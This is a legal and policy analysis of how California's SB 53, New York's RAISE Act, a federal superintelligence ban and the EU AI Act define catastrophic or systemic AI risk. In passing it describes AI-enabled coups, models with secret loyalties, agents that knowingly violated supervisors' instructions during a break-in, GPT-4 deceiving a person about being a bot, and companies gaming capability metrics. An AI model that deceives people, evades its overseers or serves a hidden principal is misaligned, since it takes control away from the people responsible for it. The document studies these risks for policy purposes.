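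A serious objection is that AI research also needs experiments, which require chips. A software improvement could let a company run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, but each copy would have less computing power for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, progress could speed up for a while and then slow down. It is still unclear how much this matters.

Neither law lists research among the kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk. A model that designs a better training method on its developer's instructions isn't helping with a weapon, attacking anyone or evading control. It could do all of the developer's research without that work alone creating a catastrophic risk as the laws define it.

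But the wording could cover the indirect danger. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the risk is that a developer's use of "a frontier model" will materially contribute to harm from an incident involving "a frontier model" doing something on the list. Because the second phrase is "a frontier model" rather than "the frontier model" or "that model", the two could be different models. If a company uses model A to design model B, and B later shuts down a power grid on its own, the company's use of A has contributed to an incident involving a frontier model, B. New York's text has the same two phrases.

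The company would reply that it will assess B once B exists, and that nobody can foresee what a model will do before it has been designed. That is reasonable when B is five generations away, but less so when B is next in line and the company has itself warned that automated research could produce models it can't control. The definition is probably best read as covering automated research once the developer can foresee a successor engaging in listed conduct and causing harm above the threshold. The main benefit of counting the research is that the developer would have to address the danger before training the successor.

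The definition leaves out dangers that come from the speed of AI progress alone. If progress became twice as fast, a summary sent to the state every three months would cover six months of progress at the old rate, and the yearly review of the framework would cover two years of it. Governments and other companies would have less time to prepare for each new ability, but the definition doesn't count this because it requires harm from an incident.

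Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* finds no specific legal constraints on what labs can do with systems that result from recursive self-improvement, and describes the country as relying mainly on faith in the labs. It nonetheless argues against imposing standards now, on the grounds that policymakers are unlikely to design them well. That objection applies less to disclosure, because a company can report what share of its research its models do before anyone has worked out a safe level.

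### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could lead to a catastrophe in which people permanently lose their influence, without a sudden jump in ability or any model seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. The effects reinforce each other because economic power can be used to shape politics, which in turn shapes the economy.

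Suppose that over 30 years, companies replace most of their employees with AI, and a government comes to collect 80% of its revenue from a few AI firms instead of from taxes on wages. Strikes no longer threaten anyone. Ministers still hold elections, but they pay more attention to the firms and let AI models draft the budget because the models do it better.

None of this fits the definition. Nobody dies or loses property, at least at first, and there is no single incident. The models do what their users ask, so they engage in none of the listed conduct. Even if people eventually starved because they had nothing left to bargain with, the deaths would result from thousands of lawful decisions. The nested-harm argument doesn't apply because the large harm contains no smaller one that qualifies.

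The obvious objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would notice they were losing power and resist. If models really serve their users, a voter could ask one whether a policy will leave them powerless, and then vote against it. People who own shares in AI firms would also keep some influence. But companies and countries can see this loss of power coming and still have a reason to carry on. A company that keeps its human staff may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down may fear falling behind its neighbors. This seems right about companies, but less so about countries, which sometimes accept lower growth for things their citizens want.

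The omission of gradual disempowerment is the easiest to defend. No single developer causes it, and a developer has no special ability to predict how a tax system will change over 30 years. Adding it to the definition would mean dropping the single-incident rule, creating a new kind of harm and deleting the list of conduct. The resulting disclosures would probably be essays about the future of society, and tax, labor and election laws are better tools for addressing this risk.

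### A small group seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) points out that people who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and either can refuse. AI could do those jobs instead. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that an army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them for planning, hacking and weapons design.

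Suppose the head of an AI company directs thousands of copies of a model to disable the army's communications and take over armed drones, which kill 200 people in one night. The deaths exceed the harm threshold, and a court would probably treat the attack as a single incident. But people involved in the plot supervise the model throughout, and supervision by criminals seems to count, so neither the cyberattack nor the killings would qualify. The model also has not obviously evaded control, because it is obeying the head of the company that made it.

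The same attack would count if the model had planned it for its own purposes, or if the plotters had used the model to make nerve gas. It doesn't clearly count when people use conventional force and keep control of the model. A coup that killed nobody would be further outside the definition, because overthrowing a constitution isn't property damage.

Secret loyalties are easier to bring under the definition. If the army believes that a model follows its orders, but the model secretly serves an executive at the company that developed it, the model is evading its user's control. The state could also argue that the model is evading its developer's control, because the developer is the company and the executive had no authority to plant the loyalty. That argument is harder to make the more senior the executive is. A chief executive with full control of the company can claim that a model loyal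 to him is under the developer's control.

The usual objection to Davidson and colleagues is that the plotters wouldn't be the only people with AI, since several companies have comparable models and the army, the courts and rival politicians would have them too. Davidson and colleagues answer that automated research could let one project get far ahead of the others. Their scenario is therefore most worrying if r turns out to be well above 1.

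A disclosure law is also limited in practice because a company whose chief executive is planning a coup won't disclose the plan in its framework. An engineer who finds the model's secret loyalty is a more useful source, and SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". If the loyalty doesn't meet the definition, that protection doesn't apply. The engineer could still rely on other grounds, such as a false statement in the company's published reports, or on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Training a model to favor its maker may not be illegal, though, even if a coup plainly is.

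### The exclusion for lawful federal activity

Neither law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Lawmakers added this exclusion to SB 53 in 2025 as one of the changes meant to satisfy opponents, and New York copied it.

A military cyberattack is the clearest case. Suppose the armed forces lawfully use a frontier model to attack an enemy's power grid, with no person supervising it, and the attack does $2 billion in damage. Without the exclusion for lawful federal activity, this would meet every part of the definition, and the developer might have to describe the risk in a public document. States generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations, so lawmakers had good reason to avoid doing so.

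The word "lawful" means that the exclusion shouldn't protect a president who uses AI to stay in power illegally. But it is hard to decide at the time what is lawful. Government lawyers would presumably write an opinion approving each step, and a court might take a year to reject it. Some steps could be legal on their own, such as buying AI systems, dismissing officials or declaring an emergency. A developer that asked its own lawyers whether it had to treat a federal customer as a source of catastrophic risk would probably get a cautious answer and leave the subject out.

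The exclusion may matter less than it appears to, because a coup in which officials closely direct the model usually fails the conduct test anyway. It matters most for secret loyalties and for models that run military systems unsupervised. If a model escapes its operators during a lawful mission and kills 100 civilians, the developer could argue that the risk came from the mission. The state could answer that the mission was the government's activity but the escape was not, which seems the better argument.

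The exclusion applies only to the federal government, so it doesn't cover a state governor or a foreign ruler. The New York State Legislature's amended text defines "person" as an individual, business or other nongovernmental group, and only a person can be a frontier developer, so a public agency that trained its own frontier model would have no duties under the law. SB 53's own list of definitions doesn't include "person".

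### Mass persuasion and mass unemployment

The California committee's September 2025 analysis cites a randomized trial as evidence that chatbots can be more persuasive than people in conversation, especially when they have personal information about the listener. It also describes a secret experiment on Reddit, in which researchers' chatbots posed as real people to change users' minds. One claimed to be a Black man and criticized the Black Lives Matter movement. The analysis quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who imagines this leading to a world where people's beliefs depend almost entirely on which AI systems they talk to, and where they can no longer agree on basic facts or solve problems together.

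A model that swung a national election would meet neither half of the harm threshold, and persuading voters isn't listed conduct. Persuasion can count in a few cases. An unsupervised model that deliberately incited a crowd to kill 60 people might be engaging in listed conduct, because a human who did the same could be guilty of murder as an accomplice. If it deceived thousands of people into handing over their savings, that would be theft by false pretense, but the losses would probably come from thousands of separate incidents, and the threshold requires a single one.

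The definition's list of conduct can exclude a disaster that might otherwise qualify. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Suppose a model acting alone started a similar run with a false rumor, and the bank's collapse cost its bondholders $2 billion. Their loss could count as a loss of property because bonds aren't equity, and the run is arguably a single incident. But the definition would still exclude it, because spreading a rumor isn't a cyberattack, and it isn't murder, assault, extortion or theft unless the model was trying to get someone's money.

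One serious objection to Hendrycks's argument is that people hear from many sources, so a message that works in a short experiment may have little effect after a year of competing messages, many of them also written by AI. Another objection is that a law requiring companies to treat political persuasion as a catastrophe would be open to a First Amendment challenge. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on those grounds.

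Mass unemployment falls even further outside the definition. Unearned wages aren't normally property, the layoffs wouldn't be a single incident, and replacing a worker isn't listed conduct. This would be true even if 10 million people lost jobs that paid $60,000 a year, although the $600 billion in lost annual wages would be 600 times the $1 billion property threshold. If the affected companies' share prices also collapsed, the equity exclusion would apply to those losses.

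The argument for including job losses from automation is that the harm could be enormous, but a model's developer often doesn't know which customers are laying people off. Employers do know, and New York already asks them whether automation was a cause when they file notice of a mass layoff.

### Many interacting agents

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, describes AI agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat security protocols and hack other companies. The definition should cover agents working collectively even though it refers to "a frontier model" in the singular, because both states have a general rule that the singular in a statute includes the plural. A thousand copies of one model that attack a power company together count as readily as one copy would.

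Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan, Jesse Clifton and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that testing agents one at a time can miss dangers that appear only when agents interact. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and some may collude when people want them to compete.

Suppose hospitals use purchasing agents built on models from four developers. A factory that makes intravenous fluid closes, and each agent reacts to falling stocks by ordering extra. The agents then respond to one another's orders with bigger ones. Within two days the warehouses are empty, and 80 patients die in hospitals whose agents ordered too late.

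The deaths exceed the harm threshold, and a court might call the shortage a single incident. Four developers each contributed something, and if courts follow the California asbestos cases, a contribution only has to be more than negligible. The exclusion for harm "in combination with other software" doesn't apply to a developer whose model materially contributed. But as with the hospital overdose, the definition doesn't cover the shortage, because the agents' conduct doesn't qualify. They ordered supplies as intended, which isn't an attack or a crime, and none of them escaped its user's control.

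Foreseeability is also a problem when models from different developers interact. Each developer can test its own model thoroughly and find nothing wrong, and neither law requires it to test the model alongside a competitor's. Something similar happened in the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacting to one another helped erase almost $1 trillion in US share value within minutes, though most of it returned the same day. The equity exclusion would rule out such an event anyway.

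The worst known incidents involving groups of agents look nothing like the hospital example. In the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of agents running one company's models did something the definition already lists. That suggests the definition covers the more pressing problem and misses harmless-looking actions that add up to a disaster. A hospital regulator or an exchange can probably do more about those than a model developer can. Still, a developer whose models run half of a market's agents has important information about that market, and neither law gives the developer a reason to examine it.

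### What lawmakers knew

California's legislature considered these subjects. The September 2025 committee analysis defines AGI and reports that "the finish line may not be far away". It describes someone tasking an AGI with creating its own successor, and calls this a technological singularity. It takes three categories of risk from the first International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risk. Under systemic risk, it discusses how a few companies dominate the market, how a flaw in one widely used model could spread through healthcare and finance, and how people in control of powerful systems could use them "to suppress dissent". It calls the implications for labor displacement, inequality and democracy potentially profound.

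SB 53 covers part of the first two categories, malicious use and malfunctions, and almost none of the third, systemic risk. Its findings refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples, but they don't mention systemic risk. The omission looks deliberate, since whoever wrote the findings had worked through all three categories. New York's findings mention catastrophic risks without naming any categories.

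A committee staff analysis is only moderate evidence of what legislators thought. It shows what information they had, and courts consult such documents, but it doesn't show why anyone voted for the bill.

The committee says it listed this conduct because each item once required expert knowledge that a frontier model can now supply. That explains the weapons and cyberattacks quite well, but not the omission of automated research, which also used to require experts.

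SB 53 covers loss of human control but leaves out workforce displacement. The committee lists workforce displacement and deepfakes among the risks that have already had real effects, and puts loss of control among the "less-established" risks that are still debated. So the strength of the evidence can't have been the main test, although the Reason Foundation praises the bill for being built around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". Lawmakers seem to have looked for sudden disasters that one developer could cause, and they were willing to include some speculative ones.

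That is a sensible principle for a first law, but it works poorly for automated research. The reasons for leaving out gradual disempowerment and unemployment don't apply there, because one developer is clearly responsible and has nearly all the information, and the danger could develop quickly.

### Who can change the definition in California

The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53 covers only which models and developers the law applies to, so it won't prompt the legislature to change the definition of catastrophic risk, though the legislature can amend the law at any time. The department must consider how easily a company can tell in advance that it is covered and whether outsiders can verify this, and it must align with any federal definition as far as that fits the law's purposes.

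According to the committee, the department may recommend criteria based on capability instead of computing power or revenue. The department could therefore advise the legislature to cover a small company because its model can automate AI research, and the company's framework could still omit automated research. The statute doesn't ask the department to raise this issue, but nothing forbids it from doing so.

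New bills also take effect slowly. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that California bills usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. An urgency clause avoids the wait but needs a two-thirds vote, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. SB 53 first passed the Senate 37 to 0, so a two-thirds vote isn't impossible for an AI safety bill, though one that restricted companies more would lose some of those votes.

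Newsom's September order asked state agencies to recommend changes to AI safety law. It lists, as a minimum, on-site auditors, independent checks of companies' frameworks, a "kill switch", and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include recently reported losses of control. The list doesn't mention the definition of catastrophic risk.

The recommendations, released on 18 November, call for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and authority to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety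 Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

A cap would bring automated research under California law directly, without anyone arguing about model A and model B, but much would depend on its wording. The governor's announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Under that wording, a company could stay outside the cap by keeping one person in the process. If AI did 95% of the work almost instantly and people did the other 5% at their usual speed, a project could go up to 20 times faster and still have human input.

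The announcement also says the cap is meant to reduce "catastrophic harm", a phrase that SB 53 doesn't define. If a bill used the statutory term "catastrophic risk" instead, the state might be able to use the cap only when it could foresee a single incident involving conduct listed in the statute. It would be safer to define the cap by the share of research that models do, or by how much they speed it up.

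### What New York's office can do

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has a broader mandate, because it can recommend changes to any part of RAISE in its yearly reports, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature would still have to pass any changes.

The office can also make rules by itself under section 1429, but only "to implement the provisions of this article". It could explain what "evading the control" means, or state that a developer's use of one model to build another can contribute to a catastrophic risk. It couldn't add mass unemployment to the list of conduct or lower the casualty threshold to 20. New York's highest court set a limit of this kind in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) by striking down a health agency's smoking rules because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

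A second sentence in section 1429 may be more useful. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency, provided they are consistent with the law's underlying purpose. The sentence doesn't mention catastrophic risk, so the office could plausibly require large developers to report how much of their AI research their models do, even if that research falls outside the definition.

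A court would probably read "may consider" as allowing the office to impose new requirements. Companies would object that it only allows the office to think about them, but that reading would make the sentence nearly pointless in a section headed "rulemaking authority". Companies would have a better argument under *Boreali* if the office asked for reports on jobs or elections, which have little to do with the dangers the legislature described. Automated research is much closer. A rule about it would require only disclosure, like most of the law, and the office could adopt one before its first report in 2028.

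## Definitions based on capability, AGI or systemic risk

A law can also define dangerous AI by what it can do, whether or not anyone can foresee a particular disaster. A bill in Congress would ban systems that outperform people at most mental tasks. The European Union regulates "systemic risk", which depends partly on how a model compares with the most advanced ones. California and New York based their definitions on harm instead, and lawmakers only partly explained why.

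### Why the states defined harm

The harm-based definition predates both Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his working group's report. SB 1047 already relied on a list of critical harms in March 2024, six months before the veto. At most, the veto and the report explain why Senator Wiener kept this approach in SB 53.

In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom refused to settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The literal meaning is that he wanted better evidence about capabilities. He didn't criticize the bill's list of harms or mention AGI.

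The working group briefly discussed AGI. Bommasani and colleagues call it an "uncertain variable" that could shape AI's benefits and costs, and report that experts disagree about how to define it, how to measure it, and whether anyone can build it. They wanted policy to rest on evidence, including simulations and forecasts as well as past harm. Their advice to focus on marginal risk also favors a definition based on harm, because researchers can at least try to measure how much a model adds to what a terrorist could already do. They can't measure how close a model is to AGI while experts define the term differently.

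The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had similar doubts, describing AGI and the technological singularity as "vaguely-defined milestones" that some experts don't expect soon, or ever. It also described what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma": rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act.

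None of this is a stated reason for leaving AGI out, because the committee never links its doubts about the term to the wording of the definition. In his statement in the committee's analysis, Wiener promises "carefully defined" incident reports and argues that safety doesn't stifle success, but he doesn't mention AGI.

Wiener may have used a definition based on harm because he already had one, and reusing it was less work than writing another. The definition may also have had political appeal, since a legislator who thinks AGI is science fiction can still vote for a bill about nerve gas and cyberattacks. SB 53 passed this committee 10 to 0 at its earlier hearing, and the Reason Foundation, which is generally wary of regulation, praised the bill for being narrow. But the votes don't show that anyone chose the definition for political reasons.

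In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described similar bills in Illinois and New York that would have required companies to publish protocols for AI's "most severe risks" and undergo yearly outside audits.

### AGI as a legal term

The committee and the working group both quote the International AI Safety Report's definition of AGI, under which a system must at least match people at "all or almost all" mental tasks. A court applying this definition would need to know which people to compare the model with, since matching the average adult at contract law is much easier than matching the best contract lawyer in the country. It would also need a list of tasks, and the result would depend on how that list was drawn up. For example, a model that writes well would get one point if writing counted as a single task, but four if letters, reports, speeches and poems counted separately.

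Definitions of superintelligence, which usually means AI beyond AGI, have the same problems. They also differ from one another more than they first seem to.

| Where the definition appears | What the model must do | On how many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, AGI | Equal or surpass people | All or almost all |
| Sponsors' summary of the federal ban, 3 September 2026 | Match or exceed people | A "broad range" |
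| The federal ban as introduced, 23 September 2026 | Exceed people | Most |
| Draft international agreement, 2025 | Be smarter than people | All |

The summary is from Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the wording of the introduced bill follows Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The last row comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades.

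Suppose a model beats people on 40 of 100 tasks, ties on 45 and loses on 15. It meets the definition of superintelligence in the sponsors' summary, because it matches or beats people on 85 tasks, which is a broad range, but not the one in the introduced bill, because 40 isn't most. A better model that beats people on 60 tasks, ties on 25 and loses on 15 would meet the bill's definition. It probably still wouldn't be AGI, since 85 out of 100 is hardly "almost all". A model could therefore be superintelligent under the bill before it was AGI, although most people use "superintelligent" to mean more capable than AGI.

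Private companies have run into the same difficulty. OpenAI and Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to press reports in 2024, they had tied the term to about $100 billion in profits, a measure that can at least be checked. In October 2025, they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Two companies can leave that decision to a panel under a contract, but a criminal law has to tell people in advance what it prohibits.

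A vague definition does less damage when nobody faces a penalty, because committees and testing programs can work with a rough idea of AGI and refine it as they go. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), sponsored by Senator Mike Rounds, would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by April 2026. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would create a federal testing program to help Congress determine, among other things, whether AI systems could reach superintelligence.

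### The federal superintelligence ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most direct attempt to regulate by capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes the bill's purpose as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control".

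Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders also cited the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. California officials had concluded that the break-in did not require a report under SB 53.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion doesn't require general intelligence. It is also harder to test, because nobody can safely let a system attempt these acts. The sponsors' earlier summary counted "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment. Under that wording, a model that could carry out a coup would qualify, even if people were directing it.

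The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but display a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six of these characteristics and that displaying one is enough. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

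Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

Separately, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and RAISE. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

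Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. Its best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who wrote in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers "automate", which has no such qualifier.

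The trait about deceiving humans is probably even broader. The California committee's analysis describes a 2023 test in which GPT-4 tried to get a person to solve a puzzle meant to block bots. When the person asked whether it was a bot, the model claimed to be a human with a vision impairment. GPT-4 therefore seems to have had the capacity to deceive humans more than three years before the bill. A court might narrow the trait by requiring that the deception "could lead to" superintelligence, but almost any ability could contribute to superintelligence in some way.

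Sanders and Casar could reply that they intend the bill to cover current systems. They think AI companies are already losing control, so they would see no use in a law that exempted every existing model. That reply addresses the complaint that the bill is broad, but not that it is unclear. Reason points out that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who kept working on a model, knowing that it sometimes helped with AI research, would have to guess whether it helped enough to put them at risk of prison.

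The bill is unlikely to pass in its current form. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered its chances poor in a Republican-controlled Congress, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. *Reason* reports that Casar now wants a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could attract some Republicans. Its drafters will have to define recursive self-improvement, because the current bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

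### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk by both capability and harm. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale.

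This definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. A model that slowly distorted elections across Europe could pose a systemic risk, even though it would meet neither part of the states' harm threshold.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. This keeps the law focused on the leading models, but a model can still be dangerous after others surpass it. If the best model of 2026 can help someone make a pathogen, a model with the same abilities in 2029 can too, although it may be far behind the leaders by then.

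In practice, the EU mostly relies on computing power. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. For example, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, which is evidence of the model's reach rather than its danger.

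The Act's definition is too general to tell a developer what to test for, so much of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offense
- harmful manipulation

The state definition covers at least part of the first three risks in the EU code but not the fourth, harmful manipulation. The EU code is also broader on cyberattacks because it includes help given to human hackers. Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, including risks to fundamental rights and to society.

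The EU can use broad terms partly because a systemic risk triggers duties to evaluate the model, reduce the risk, secure the model and report serious incidents, rather than making the model illegal. The penalties are much higher than in California or New York, though, at up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with revenue of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million.

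### Three cases

Suppose a developer trains three general-purpose models with 2 × 10^26 operations each, enough to exceed every size threshold in these laws. The first, the weapons model, can guide someone with basic training through making a pathogen that could kill thousands. The second, the research model, does most of the developer's AI research and has never harmed anyone. The third, the office model, drafts reports and fills in spreadsheets, and tests have found no dangerous ability in weapons, hacking or AI research.

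| Definition | Weapons model | Research model | Office model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53 and RAISE) | Yes, if mass casualties are a foreseeable and material risk | Probably only through a dangerous successor | No |
| AGI, if a law used the term | Only if it is as good as people at almost everything | Same test | Same test |
| Superintelligence (federal bill) | Only if it beats people at most tasks or could disempower humanity | Same test | Same test |
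| Precursor characteristics (federal bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes on a literal reading, if it can deceive people |
| Systemic risk (EU) | Yes | Yes, if the developer sells it in the EU | Presumed, but the developer can argue otherwise |

The best argument for the states' approach is that a model can help someone develop a pathogen as a weapon without being good at everything. A law that applied only to AGI could fail to cover that model, yet it might cover a harmless office model just because it was good at a wide range of tasks.

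The research model is the best argument for listing capabilities. The state definition probably covers it only if it leads to a dangerous successor, but under the federal bill the ability to automate research is enough. The EU code is close to the federal bill, because its description of loss of control includes models that create or improve other AI on their own.

SB 53 and RAISE cover a developer's internal use of its models, but the EU's AI Act may not. The Act's duties mainly depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market, and its preamble indicates that a model used purely for internal processes may fall outside them. A company that kept its research model to itself would have a good argument that the duties didn't apply.

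These definitions depend little on what customers do with a model, as the office model shows. It poses no catastrophic risk under the state definition because the tests found nothing dangerous, not because its customers are accountants. If it could also design pathogens, its developer couldn't dismiss the risk by pointing out that nobody had asked it to. Even without that ability, it is a frontier model, so its developer still has to publish a transparency report. The federal bill would have stopped its development at least during the pause, whatever the tests showed.

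These definitions can also miss dangerous systems that are narrow. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, researchers in 2022 changed a drug-design system to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The system wasn't a general-purpose model, so SB 53, RAISE and the EU's rules on systemic risk wouldn't cover it, and neither would any sensible definition of AGI. Of the definitions in the table, only the bill's list of precursor characteristics seems to cover it. Newsom had warned about this kind of smaller, specialized model in his veto message.

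### Whether anyone can measure capability

Regulating by capability would be easier if one number showed how capable a model was. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that this measure was suggested by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

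To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model some text and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. (Models really predict pieces of words, but the idea is the same.) For probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

**Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)**

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

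Perplexity has advantages as a legal measure. It takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to agree on a list of cognitive tasks. It also tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power, so a company can often forecast a large model's score from smaller ones. A regulator could therefore estimate, before training ends, when a model would reach a limit.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

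The last objection is that a company that had reached a perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable without lowering their perplexity further. Companies now train a model first to predict text, which lowers its perplexity, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks such as fixing software. The second stage can make a model much better at its work without improving its text predictions, and it sometimes makes them worse. The company could therefore stop improving the first stage and spend its money on the second.

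The measure wouldn't be hard to game either. A company would want a bad score, and it could get one by training its model to predict the test passages poorly while leaving the model's other abilities alone. Regulators could respond by keeping the passages secret and testing the model before any later training, but they would then be measuring something different from the product people use.

Perplexity is also an awkward measure for comparing models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small language models of the time predicted text better than people. Those models couldn't do most office jobs, so a limit would have to be set somewhere above human performance, and perplexity alone can't show how far above is dangerous.

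Perplexity can't distinguish between the three models in the earlier example either. If the developer trained them on similar text, they could have nearly the same perplexity, even though one can help make a pathogen and another can only write reports. Tests for particular abilities are better at telling such models apart, which is why companies use these tests in their own frameworks. But Bommasani and colleagues note that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, and a company's tests can miss an ability that its model has.

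Harm is also hard to measure before it occurs. Investigators can count the victims after an attack, but a developer has to estimate the chance of an event that may never have happened before, which is at least as hard as measuring an ability. Computing power is the only quantity in any of these laws that a company can measure precisely in advance, but it is the weakest indicator of what a model can do.

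### The cost of each kind of mistake

The harm from over-inclusion depends on what the law requires for the models it covers. Suppose a capability test flags 50 models, 45 of which would never have hurt anyone. If the law requires a $1 million risk assessment for each flagged model, wrongly including those 45 costs $45 million. If the law bans the flagged models, and each of the 45 would have been worth $1 billion to the public, the mistakes cost $45 billion.

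It is a little puzzling that SB 53 and RAISE use a narrow definition, since they mostly require companies to publish documents and including some harmless models would have added little burden. The federal bill, a ban with prison sentences, needs a much more precise definition but has the broadest list.

Supporters of a ban have a serious answer, which is that failing to ban one dangerous model could do far more harm than 45 mistaken bans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* discusses how governments should respond even if the chance of human extinction is "only" 10%. The Department of Transportation values a life at $13.7 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of about $110 quadrillion. A ban that cost $45 billion would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 2.4 million. Few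 people would take the calculation literally, but it shows that the two sides' disagreement isn't really about the cost of banning harmless models.

They disagree more about whether a ban would lower the risk at all. If American companies stopped and others continued, the same systems might appear a year or two later somewhere with weaker safeguards. Roll Call reports that some people in the industry have objected to a mandatory domestic pause for this reason. The bill would direct the new department to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause wouldn't depend on them. The California and New York laws avoid this problem because they don't require a pause.

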